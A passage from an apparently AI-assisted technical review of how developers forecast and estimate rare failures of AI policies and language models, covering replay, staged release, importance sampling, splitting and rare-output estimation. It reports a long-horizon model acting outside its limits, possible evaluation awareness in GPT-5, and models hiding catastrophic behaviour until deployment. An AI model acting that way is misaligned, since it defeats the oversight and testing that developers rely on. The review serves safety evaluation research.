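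Assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one worked surprisingly well. Replay gave the better forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and a test planned in advance found no overall advantage. Where rates had changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, replay did better, winning in 8 of 11 categories.

The method assumes that recent conversations resemble future ones and that graders can identify misbehaviour. To identify deception, graders often rely on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

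Replay also requires private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether outside evaluators could use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

Agents are harder to replay because they change files and use outside services. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code,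 past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Bounds that allow for a mismatch

A developer who can bound how much more common high scores become in deployment can correct for the difference by forecasting for a larger number of tasks. Suppose that, above some threshold, the fraction of tasks exceeding any given score is at most ρ times as large in deployment as in the evaluation source. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the deployment's Q(N) is then at most the evaluation source's Q(ρN), provided that Q(ρN) lies above the threshold. With ρ = 10, a developer deploying on one million tasks would forecast for ten million.

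The correction fails for a completely new kind of task. In the mixture at the start of this section, scores above 50 are about 5 × 10¹⁵ times as common in deployment as in the evaluation source, so no practical value of ρ would cover them. Even when ρ is correct, the fitted line has error, so the result is not a guaranteed upper limit.

Another option is to reweight the evaluation results. Ek and Zachariah (2023), in *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data*, use results from a trial to limit the loss of a person in a wider population. They need that population's characteristics but not its outcomes. Applied to prompts, the method would have three steps:

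1. Score the evaluation prompts and collect unscored prompts from deployment.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the odds that a prompt with given features comes from deployment, and weight the evaluation scores by those odds.
3. Allow the odds to be wrong by a factor of up to Γ in either direction, and calculate a loss limit that holds throughout that range.

No one can know the right Γ, but Ek and Zachariah suggest leaving out a known characteristic and checking how much the odds change. When they left out age, income or education in one dataset, the odds changed by less than a factor of 2. A Γ between 1.5 and 2 is credible if any unrecorded influence is weaker than these three.

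A larger Γ makes the limit safer but less useful. In one experiment, the method gave a limit below the maximum possible loss for 95% of the population with Γ = 1, and for 90% with Γ = 2. For the rest it could only give the maximum, so it is poorly suited to limiting the loss on the worst one task in a million.

Suwandi's bound instead sets aside situations that training rarely reached. Call a situation poorly covered if deployment reaches it more than c times as often as training did. For an agent whose returns lie between 0 and 1, the error in its predicted average return is at most

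δ + √(0.35cη).

Here δ is the probability that a run enters a poorly covered situation, and η is the learned model's excess prediction error during training, in bits per run. With δ = 0.01, c = 10 and η = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.029. Raising c makes fewer situations count as poorly covered but increases the second term. In general, neither term can be avoided. For example, if an agent takes an untested action with probability q, its predicted return can be wrong by q even when η is zero.

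The main difficulty is that δ depends on the real environment, and Suwandi does not claim that a developer can estimate it from limited data. The bound is also too coarse for very rare events. If a disaster has a probability of one in a million under the learned model, the figures above imply only that its true probability is below about 3%.

### Staged release and new forecasts

Releasing a policy in stages avoids one very long extrapolation. Each stage serves as the evaluation set for the next, larger one. After a stage of M tasks without a failure, the 3/M rule gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 30 expected failures in a stage ten times as large, or six in a stage twice as large. Going from 1,000 tasks to a billion takes six tenfold stages or about twenty doublings, so a developer who tolerates fewer failures has to wait longer.

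This calculation assumes that each stage's tasks resemble the next stage's. Early users are often employees or volunteers, who may have different needs from the public and less interest in attacking the system. Someone also has to notice the failures, which now happen in real use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a release that stopped at an early stage. The company gave a limited group of employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. The existing evaluations had not detected this behaviour.

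OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These results are the company's own account. Tests built from past incidents also mainly check for failures that have already happened.

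A developer can also update a tail forecast as deployment scores arrive. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest comparing the quantiles of evaluation and deployment scores as far into the tail as both samples reach. With 1,000 evaluation scores and 100,000 deployment scores, that is about one task in 1,000. The deployment scores alone reach about one in 100,000, and the developer can make a new forecast from there. Any claim about rarer tasks still depends on an assumption about the tail.

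Forecasts can become outdated quickly. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation. They suggest using the most recent traffic, which requires continually scoring users' conversations. This takes computing power and raises privacy concerns.

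### Forecasts in release decisions

A safety case is a structured argument, often based on evaluations, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A tail forecast could support one claim in a safety case, for example that the next stage of a release has at most a 1% chance of a serious failure. The developer would also need evidence that the deployment tasks resemble the evaluation tasks, that the model behaves the same way in both settings, and that failures don't cluster.

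Developers already use forecasts of misbehaviour rates in this way. OpenAI reports that replay has informed its safeguards and release decisions. It also warns that occasional large errors make the forecasts harder to trust, because a predicted jump in misbehaviour might come from the software. Williams and colleagues propose finalising the graders and forecasts before release, repeating the measurements afterwards, and publishing both the forecasts and the new measurements. This would give outsiders a record of how accurate a developer's forecasts have been, though mostly for common failures.

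Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with in a safety case. Apollo Research could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than in deployment. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues describes a closely related "evaluation gap" but gives no method for determining which safety claims still hold once evaluators have documented the gap.

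The chance that a forecast's assumptions are wrong can easily matter more than the risk it predicts. Suppose a forecast gives a 1% chance of a serious failure if its assumptions hold, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that they don't. If failure is certain when they don't hold, which is the worst case, the overall chance of failure is 10.9%. Lowering the forecast to 0.01% would reduce this only to about 10%. Evidence about the assumptions would help more, as would a smaller next deployment stage with a monitor that can stop it. Stopping after the first failure limits the damage only if that failure is not already catastrophic.

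## How can rare failures be sampled more often and still counted correctly?

A developer can test a policy on tasks chosen to make it fail often, then count each failure at less than full weight to correct for the choice. Importance sampling, the standard method of this kind, can in good conditions measure a one-in-a-million failure rate with about 900 runs of the policy instead of 100 million. The saving depends on the proposal, the altered distribution that supplies the tasks. If the proposal leaves out some kind of failure, the estimate is usually too low, and the usual error bars don't show this.

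### The weighted count

Let P(x) be the probability of task x in deployment, and let c(x) be 1 if the policy fails on it and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) c(x).

Suppose the test tasks come instead from a proposal that gives task x the probability R(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by R(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ R(x) × [P(x)/R(x)] × c(x).

The right-hand side is an average over tasks drawn from the proposal, in which each failure counts as its weight, w(x) = P(x)/R(x), and each success counts as zero. The estimate from n such tasks is therefore

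(1/n) × [w(x₁)c(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)c(xₙ)].

Its expected value is exactly p, so it is unbiased, provided R(x) is above zero for every task on which the policy can fail.

For example, suppose one maze layout in 1,000 contains traps, and the policy fails on 30% of those and on no others, so p is 0.0003. If the proposal makes half of all layouts trap layouts, each trap layout gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A test of 1,000 layouts then produces about 150 failures, and the weighted estimate of p is 150 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0003, which matches the true value.

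The same draws can estimate tail regret. If c(x) is 1 whenever the regret on task x reaches a chosen level, the weighted count estimates the survival function at that level. The level at which the estimated survival function drops to 1/N estimates Q(N).

### The best proposal and the saving

The ideal proposal, R(x) = P(x)c(x)/p, draws only failures, in proportion to how common they are in deployment. Every draw then has weight p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can use this proposal, because writing it down requires knowing p.

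Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that when the policy fails on a task only some of the time, the most precise proposal is instead proportional to P(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure on task x. Suppose the policy fails 1% of the time on half of all tasks and always fails on the other half. The best proposal draws tasks from the second half ten times as often as from the first, which cuts the variance by a factor of about five compared with plain sampling. A proposal proportional to P(x)f(x) would draw them a hundred times as often and be no more precise than plain sampling.

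With plain sampling, the standard error as a fraction of p is √((1 − p)/(np)). Getting it down to 10% when p is one in a million takes about 100 million runs. (Being within 10% of the true rate with 95% confidence is a stricter requirement and takes several times as many.) Now suppose the policy fails on 10% of the tasks from a proposal, and all the failures have equal weight. The same formula applies with 0.1 in place of p, so

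n = 100 × 0.9/0.1 = 900.

The developer needs more runs when the failures have unequal weights. If the standard deviation of those weights equals their mean, the developer needs 1,900 runs, and if it is three times the mean, the developer needs 9,900.

### Failures that the proposal misses

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a one-dimensional example to show how importance sampling can go wrong without any visible sign. Suppose a task is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the policy fails above 4 or below −4. Each side has a probability of 0.0000317, so the failure rate is 0.0000633. A developer who knows only about the failures above 4 draws 10,000 tasks from a normal distribution centred at 4. About half of them fail, and the reweighted estimate is close to 0.0000317, half the true rate. The standard error calculated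 from the draws is about 2% of the estimate.

The estimator is still unbiased because a draw below −4 would have a weight of at least 26 billion, which would make up for all the evaluations without such a draw. But each draw has only about a 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of landing there, so in practice every evaluation gives the low answer. If the policy also failed between −3 and −4, the estimate would be about 44 times too low, with the same apparent error. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language model outputs, calls this problem under-coverage.

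Effective sample size is a common check on importance sampling. It is

(Σw)²/Σw²,

which equals the number of draws when all weights are the same and is close to 1 when a single weight dominates. For the roughly 5,000 failures in the example it is about 1,800, which looks healthy. The formula uses only the weights of tasks that were in the sample, so it can reveal that the sampled failures have very uneven weights but not that a whole group of failures is absent. Checking that the weights of all draws, failures and successes together, average 1 doesn't help either. Leaving out a region with a probability of 0.00003 lowers that average by only 0.00003.

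One precaution against enormous weights is to take a fixed share of the draws from the original distribution. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this when choosing scenarios for robots. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10. But in the example above, only 1,000 of the 10,000 draws would then come from the original distribution, and the chance that any of these fell below −4 would be about 3%. If one did, the estimate would jump to about 16 times the true rate. Very probably none would, and the estimate would still be too low.

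A missed region lowers the estimate in proportion to its share of the failures. If it accounts for 1% of them, the estimate is 1% too low, which is harmless. *Overconservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* similarly argues that a proposal can miss the less significant regions and still be efficient, and that the traditional analysis can be too strict. But a developer who doesn't know where the failures are can't tell whether a missed region is significant.

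### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids choosing a proposal. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, so that a one-in-a-million failure becomes six successive steps of one in ten. It needs a continuous risk score, and works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 tasks from the deployment distribution and score the policy on each.
2. Set a level at the score that the top 100 tasks reach, and discard the rest.
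3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 tasks again.
4. Alter each copy through a series of small random moves. The Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects each move so that more probable tasks remain more common, and any move that takes the score below the level is rejected outright.
5. Return to step 2 with the new tasks. Stop when the level reaches the failure threshold, and multiply together the fractions that survived each step.

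The levels from six successive rounds estimate Q(10), Q(100) and so on up to Q(1,000,000), the score that one task in a million exceeds.

If the tasks at each level were independent, reaching a 10% standard error would take about 5,400 tasks per level, or 32,400 in total. But copies of the same task are not independent, and every move requires another run of the policy. With ten moves per copy, the total rises to about 275,000 runs. This is far more than a good proposal needs but a small fraction of 100 million.

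Splitting can also miss failures. Suppose layouts with many traps have high regret but layouts with one or two have low regret. Small changes then can't turn an ordinary layout into one with many traps without its regret dropping below the level, so the survivors will all be bad layouts of the ordinary kind.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) use splitting in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* to measure how often small random changes to an image change a classifier's answer. Their score is the classifier's highest output for any other class minus its output for the original class, so a score of zero or more is a failure. They also consider a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from collisions, with a separate score for each of ten safety properties. They prefer splitting to importance sampling because importance sampling works poorly when inputs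 have many dimensions.

If a network has no failures, the level will never reach zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. They found that the method could match formal verification, which tries to prove that no failure exists, and could handle larger networks. A reported zero is still weaker than a proof, because the samples may have missed a separate group of failures.

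Many tasks have no obvious score of this kind. *SCARCE* (2026) considers one such case, conversations in which some users try to jailbreak a language model. It learns a score from data that measures how close a conversation is to a violation, and then applies splitting.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal within a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different means. It also moves towards the failures in stages:

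1. Draw tasks from the current proposal, starting with the deployment distribution, and score them.
2. Set a temporary threshold that only the worst 10% (or another chosen share) reach. If this is beyond the real failure threshold, use the real one.
3. Fit a new proposal to the tasks that reach the threshold, weighting each by P(x)/R(x).
4. Repeat until the proposal produces real failures often, then draw a fresh sample from it and calculate the weighted count.

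Suppose failures are values above 4 from a standard normal distribution, and only the proposal's mean can change. The worst 10% of ordinary draws lie above 1.28 and average 1.75, which becomes the proposal's new mean. The next two rounds move the mean to about 3.3 and then to about 4.2. About 59% of draws are then failures, compared with one in 32,000 at the start.

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to simulated highway driving. The tested car shared a two-kilometre stretch of road with five others, driven by neural networks trained to imitate people in videos of real traffic. The proposal could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as the networks' driving habits, about 500 numbers in all. Each run was scored by its shortest time to collision. The resulting proposal boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it about 20% faster.

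The table gives the estimated number of dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors, for a policy that drove without camera images.

| Method | Strictest threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Plain sampling, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 14.1 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The cross-entropy method reduced the variance by a factor of about 2.5 for the rarest events and gave no benefit for the most common ones. These figures exclude the runs used to search for the proposal distribution, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. With the same total of 600,000 runs, plain sampling would have had a standard error of about 5 per million at the strictest threshold, compared with 8.9 per million for the cross-entropy method.

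The results were better for a policy that drove from camera images, where the search took only 20,000 runs. At the strictest threshold, the cross-entropy estimate was 5.9 ± 1.8 per 100,000, compared with 11.3 ± 4.6 for plain sampling. But the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the plain-sampling estimate at all four thresholds, and at one of them it was 19 per 100,000 against 43, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The proposal may have missed some of the failures, although chance could also explain the pattern.

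### Bounds that err on the high side

Arief and colleagues compared these methods on a two-dimensional problem with two separate failure regions and probabilities as small as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. With a single normal distribution as the proposal, the cross-entropy method found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A proposal made of two normal distributions did well, but choosing it requires knowing roughly how many failure regions there are.

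Their own method is designed to give an upper bound on the failure rate. They assume that if a task causes a failure, so does every task that is more extreme in all respects, such as one where the car ahead brakes harder at every moment. So if a test is safe, every task that is milder in all respects is safe too. They treat all other tasks as potential failures, use a neural network to simplify the boundary of that set, and estimate the set's probability with importance sampling. If the assumption holds, the result may be too high but can't be too low, apart from sampling error.

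In a second test, a simulated car followed a human-driven one for a minute, during which the lead driver's behaviour changed 15 times. Calculating the bound to a relative error of around 1% took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds. Plain sampling would have needed 3.7 months to check for a crash rate of 10⁻⁸. The 1% error applies only to the bound, and the true crash rate could be much lower. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a lecture on the method, acknowledges that a tester may not know whether the learned set of failures is accurate.

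### Learning from weaker agents

Splitting and the cross-entropy method need a score that rises as an episode gets closer to failure. Uesato and colleagues had only pass/fail results for the agents they studied. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid and failed when the humanoid fell over, which happened about once in 110,000 episodes. The agent was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. Testing the finished agent for the same number of episodes would have produced only two or three failures, too few to learn what they have in common.

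Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often than the finished one, so the researchers used training records to fit a predictor of the failure probability f(x) from the starting position and the stage of training. They then drew starting positions at random, accepted each with probability √f(x), and ran the finished agent only from those they accepted. The predictor doesn't need to give the right overall failure rate, because if it is too high by the same factor everywhere, the accepted positions still have the same distribution.

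The table shows how many episodes each approach needed. The first two rows are medians across five agents. The driving agent failed if it hit a wall.

| Goal | Plain sampling | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate to within a factor of 3, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the rate to within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

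For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the amount of evaluation needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,000, but reduced the amount needed to estimate how often failures occur by a factor of only 34. The second gain is smaller because an estimate has to cover all of the policy's weaknesses in roughly the right proportions, whereas a search can stop at the first one.

The estimates were accurate when checked against 20 million episodes from plain sampling for the humanoid and five million for driving. This is good evidence that the proposals covered the important failures, but a developer who could run that many episodes wouldn't need importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures are unlike those of its predecessors. To reduce that risk, their humanoid predictor gave higher failure probabilities to starting positions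 unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside and using the plain estimate if that run finds several failures, which at worst doubles the number of episodes needed.

The predictor also helped with choosing between policies. Of 50 humanoid agents saved during training, 36 never failed in a plain evaluation, so its results gave no way to rank those 36. The agent chosen using the predictor-guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using the plain evaluation.

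### Work in 2025 and 2026

More recent work still treats underestimation as the main difficulty. *Black-Box Rare-Event Simulation for Safety Testing of AI Agents* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews splitting and the cross-entropy method and emphasizes that their estimates can be too low in ways that are hard to notice. It also compares how well different confidence intervals for plain sampling guard against this error, and ends with the upper-bound approach described above.

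Robotics researchers now often use learned risk predictors to choose training data. He et al. train one on a robot's successes and failures, then use it to pick terrain, pushes or starting scenes that are likely to cause failures. They extend a 2026 driving method in which a specialist policy takes over when the predicted risk is high. Their combined policies failed 59% to 67% less often than the originals in walking and manipulation tests, and 8% to 25% less often on benchmarks for models that follow visual and verbal instructions. They describe the predictor's output as a ranking, not a calibrated probability. A ranking is enough for importance sampling because the weights use the recorded probability of drawing each scenario, which is known even if the predicted risk is wrong.

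Long tasks remain hard because the weights of runs can vary enormously. If the proposal changes the pushes on a robot at every step, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 50 steps has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the effective sample size for a large sample is the number of runs divided by about 70,000.

Driving researchers are also building larger simulators. The IEEE ITSS conference tutorial *Generative AI Driven Simulation for Virtual Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers methods ranging from modelling ordinary traffic to generating realistic sensor data. Its motivation for these methods is that rare events are too costly to collect on real roads.

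### Where the task distribution comes from

Every weight contains P(x), so the developer has to know how common each task is in deployment, at least relative to the proposal. O'Kelly and colleagues learned P from traffic videos, and they say the estimated accident rate is meaningful only if P is accurate. Suppose all crashes begin with another car cutting in, and real drivers do this ten times as often as simulated ones. The estimate would be about ten times too low, however many runs it uses. The proposal could still help find dangerous situations.

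Errors in the simulator's physics or sensors have a similar effect. If one run in a million ends safely in simulation but would have crashed in reality, a measured crash rate of 10⁻⁸ is compatible with a true rate of 10⁻⁶. Reducing the sampling error below the simulator's own error therefore adds little.

For language models, the task distribution is a more basic obstacle. Importance sampling reduces how many times the policy has to run, but the developer still needs just as many tasks to sample from. A maze generator can supply a billion candidates for screening by a predictor that takes little compute, but a developer has only the real user prompts it has collected, which probably don't include the rarest types. A red-teamer can write such a prompt, but nobody knows the probability that a user will send it, which is needed to calculate its weight.

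### Provoking failures on purpose

A method that makes severe failures common can itself be dangerous. In the earlier example, 900 runs from the proposal contain about 90 failures, while 900 ordinary runs would almost certainly contain none. Reaching the same precision with ordinary runs would produce about as many failures, roughly 100, but it would take 100 million runs, and few developers would ever make that many.

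Provoking failures is harmless when the crashes are simulated. Moss, Koren and colleagues cite the danger of real-world testing during development as one reason to use simulation. But if an agent has access to real accounts or networks, a test that provokes it into an attack may harm outsiders. Simulated tools, like those that Williams and colleagues used to replay coding sessions, remove most of this danger but bring back simulator error. The finished proposal also needs protection, since an attacker could use it to make the policy fail.

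### Failure rates and hard test sets

Developers often want a small set of difficult tests to run on every new version of a policy. Choosing these tests is a different problem from estimating a failure rate. If a policy fails 40 of 100 hand-picked tests, its failure rate in deployment could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, depending on how common similar tasks are.

*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for choosing a few test cases from a large pool so that a weighted average of their results comes close to the score on the whole pool. The method first runs a set of existing policies on every case. An algorithm then plays a repeated game in which one side picks the cases and weights, and the other picks the policies and the priorities among cases for which the short test is least accurate. This guards against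 changes in the policies developers will later want to test and in the tasks they will care about most.

The approach identified strong policies in a simple passing game, data from poker competitions and the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. It is meant to rank policies, so a case that all of them fail adds nothing to the comparison, however serious the failure. Such a case could still account for most of the failures in deployment.

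A search that only looks for crashes has a similar limitation, because it doesn't show how likely each crash is. Importance sampling keeps that information. O'Kelly and colleagues use it to rank the dangerous situations they find by their probability in normal traffic, so engineers can fix the most likely ones first.

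## How are rare outputs of language models estimated?

A rare output can come from an unusual prompt or from an unlikely reply to an ordinary one, and researchers have built different estimators for the two cases. Some now give usable estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only in small models and for events that a program can recognize exactly, such as a particular word appearing. For harmful answers, which a second model has to judge, plain sampling has confirmed estimates only down to about one in 10,000.

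### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton estimate how often a language model will output one particular token (a word or piece of a word). The model always picks its most likely next token, so only the input is random. Each input is a string of 21 to 34 tokens, and each token is drawn independently from a known distribution. The eight input distributions include random English words, hexadecimal characters and fragments of Python code.

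The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers. For each model and input distribution, a run of about 4.3 billion random inputs measured the true token probabilities. The targets were usually 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would have less than a 1% chance of producing a one-in-ten-million token even once.

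Two of the four methods are importance samplers. The simpler one samples each input token independently. It estimates the effect s of each possible token on the target's logit, the score the model uses to pick its next token. It then multiplies that token's probability by e^(s/T) and rescales, where a smaller T more strongly favours tokens that raise the logit. This method misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the target appears only if the last two input tokens match. The other sampler can find such combinations because it takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time.

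The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs. One fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and calculates how often that gap would reach zero. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, takes the model's final activations for each input, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits, and splits them into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else.

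If the two parts are also independent, any first part can go with any second part. Suppose the model outputs the target token when the parts add up to more than 7. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, one has parts of 4 and 0, and another has parts of 0 and 4. Neither produces the token, but combining the first part of the former with the second part of the latter gives 8, which does. The 1,000 inputs give a million such combinations, so this counts as one success in a million. The full budget of 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion of these synthetic samples. A computer can count the successes without checking each sample, because for each second part a single range of first parts produces the target, and sorting the first parts makes those in the range quick to count.

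The method needs fewer inputs than plain sampling only if both parts contribute. In an idealized case with two normally distributed parts and a target probability of 10⁻⁸, it needs about 10,000 inputs if the parts matter equally and about 28,000 if one matters twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, it needs 100 million, the same as plain sampling.

### Accuracy of the four methods

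Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

This loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio p/q, so the same tenfold error has the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. Underestimates are penalized more than overestimates, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so each method's outputs are passed through a fitted curve, ax^c + b, whose constants come from the known probabilities of the other target tokens.

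The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions. The last row shows the best constant guess, and plain sampling can do no better than this at these probabilities.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
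| Normal fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate, and the random walk did best on the largest model, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. The normal fit barely improved on a constant. But none of the methods was precise. The best loss on the four-layer model was about 1.48, the same as for an estimator that is always 3.8 times too low or always 11 times too high. With squared error on a log scale instead, the typical error on that model was a factor of about 5 for the random walk, 9 for quadratic logit decomposition and 14 for the best constant.

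Quadratic logit decomposition became more accurate with more samples, but its accuracy levelled off below that of the importance samplers. This suggests that the two parts of the activations are not independent.

### Why avoid searching for failures?

Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods, because an importance sampler returns zero if it can't find an input that produces the target. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one chosen output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would fail. But we can estimate the chosen output's probability at 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, by treating the function's output as random.

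One concern is that a model may behave well until it sees evidence that it is no longer in training. A developer could define an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. The estimate could be useful even if nobody could find an input that triggers the behaviour.

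This would work only if ordinary inputs leave some trace of the behaviour in the activations. If the relevant activations stay the same until the exact trigger appears, recombining them will produce no catastrophic samples either. The SHA-256 example avoids this problem because its structure is known in advance, but for a trained model a developer would have to justify assuming independence.

### Splitting applied to activations

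*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the independence assumption with multilevel splitting. It uses the same models, input distributions and target tokens, but searches among activations instead of inputs.

The method first fits a distribution to the final activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs. It then applies splitting to 2,000 sets of activations, scoring each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. At each level, it keeps the top 40%, copies them, and attempts 900 small random moves per copy. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, since 0.4²³ is roughly 10⁻⁹.

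Each move recalculates only the last step of the model, but each estimate requires a great many moves. An estimate takes three to seven times as long as one from the importance samplers and 300 to 400 times as long as one from quadratic logit decomposition.

The method's accuracy also depends on how well the fitted distribution matches a tail that the sample barely reaches, as with the extrapolations from high scores discussed earlier. Parulekar and Liu chose a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. On 12 difficult targets with hexadecimal inputs, 8% of the estimates made with the Student-t distribution were too low by a factor of at least 1,000, compared with 92% of those made with a normal one. The search can also find activations that no actual text would produce.

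### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu object to the fitted curve in Wu and Hilton's evaluation because it uses known probabilities to correct the estimates. A developer with a real model would not have those probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so that no correction is needed. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q,

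multiplied by p^(α − 2) so that rare and common targets count about equally. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at q = 0. The exponent α sets the relative cost of errors in the two directions. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high (about 3.0 when ε is negligible). At α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, which makes the low estimate almost five times as costly.

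The choice of α changes which method wins:

| Method | One layer, α = 1.5 | Two layers, α = 1.5 | Four layers, α = 1.5 | Four layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 4,547 |

Splitting does best when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, although quadratic logit decomposition nearly matches it on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition does best when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. This makes it a reasonable choice for ruling out catastrophes, but a poor one where false alarms do serious harm.

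The importance samplers fall from first place to last mainly because of how the loss treats estimates of zero. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu use at α = 1.5, a zero estimate gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 330 if it is 10⁻⁷, so a few zeros are enough to dominate an average. Wu and Hilton's fitted curve replaces each zero with a sensible small number, so their ranking mostly reflects the cases in which the search succeeded.

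Even the best scores are poor in absolute terms. Splitting had a loss of 28 on the four-layer model, the same as an estimator that was always off by a factor of about 250 in either direction. A few very large errors can raise the average a lot, so most estimates were probably closer than that.

The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48% of its value. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the noisiest measurements, splitting no longer beat quadratic logit decomposition on every model under equal penalties.

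### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

To study how replies vary by chance, Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. They first generated one reply to each request by always choosing the model's most likely next token. They then sampled 10,000 replies per request at the ordinary level of randomness.

When the models answered each request repeatedly instead of once, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Single replies made the Llama and Qwen models look equally safe, and made all three look much safer than they are under repeated use.

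Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample replies from a less safe variant of the same model and weight each one. The weight of a complete reply is easy to calculate from the token probabilities that the two models assign to it.

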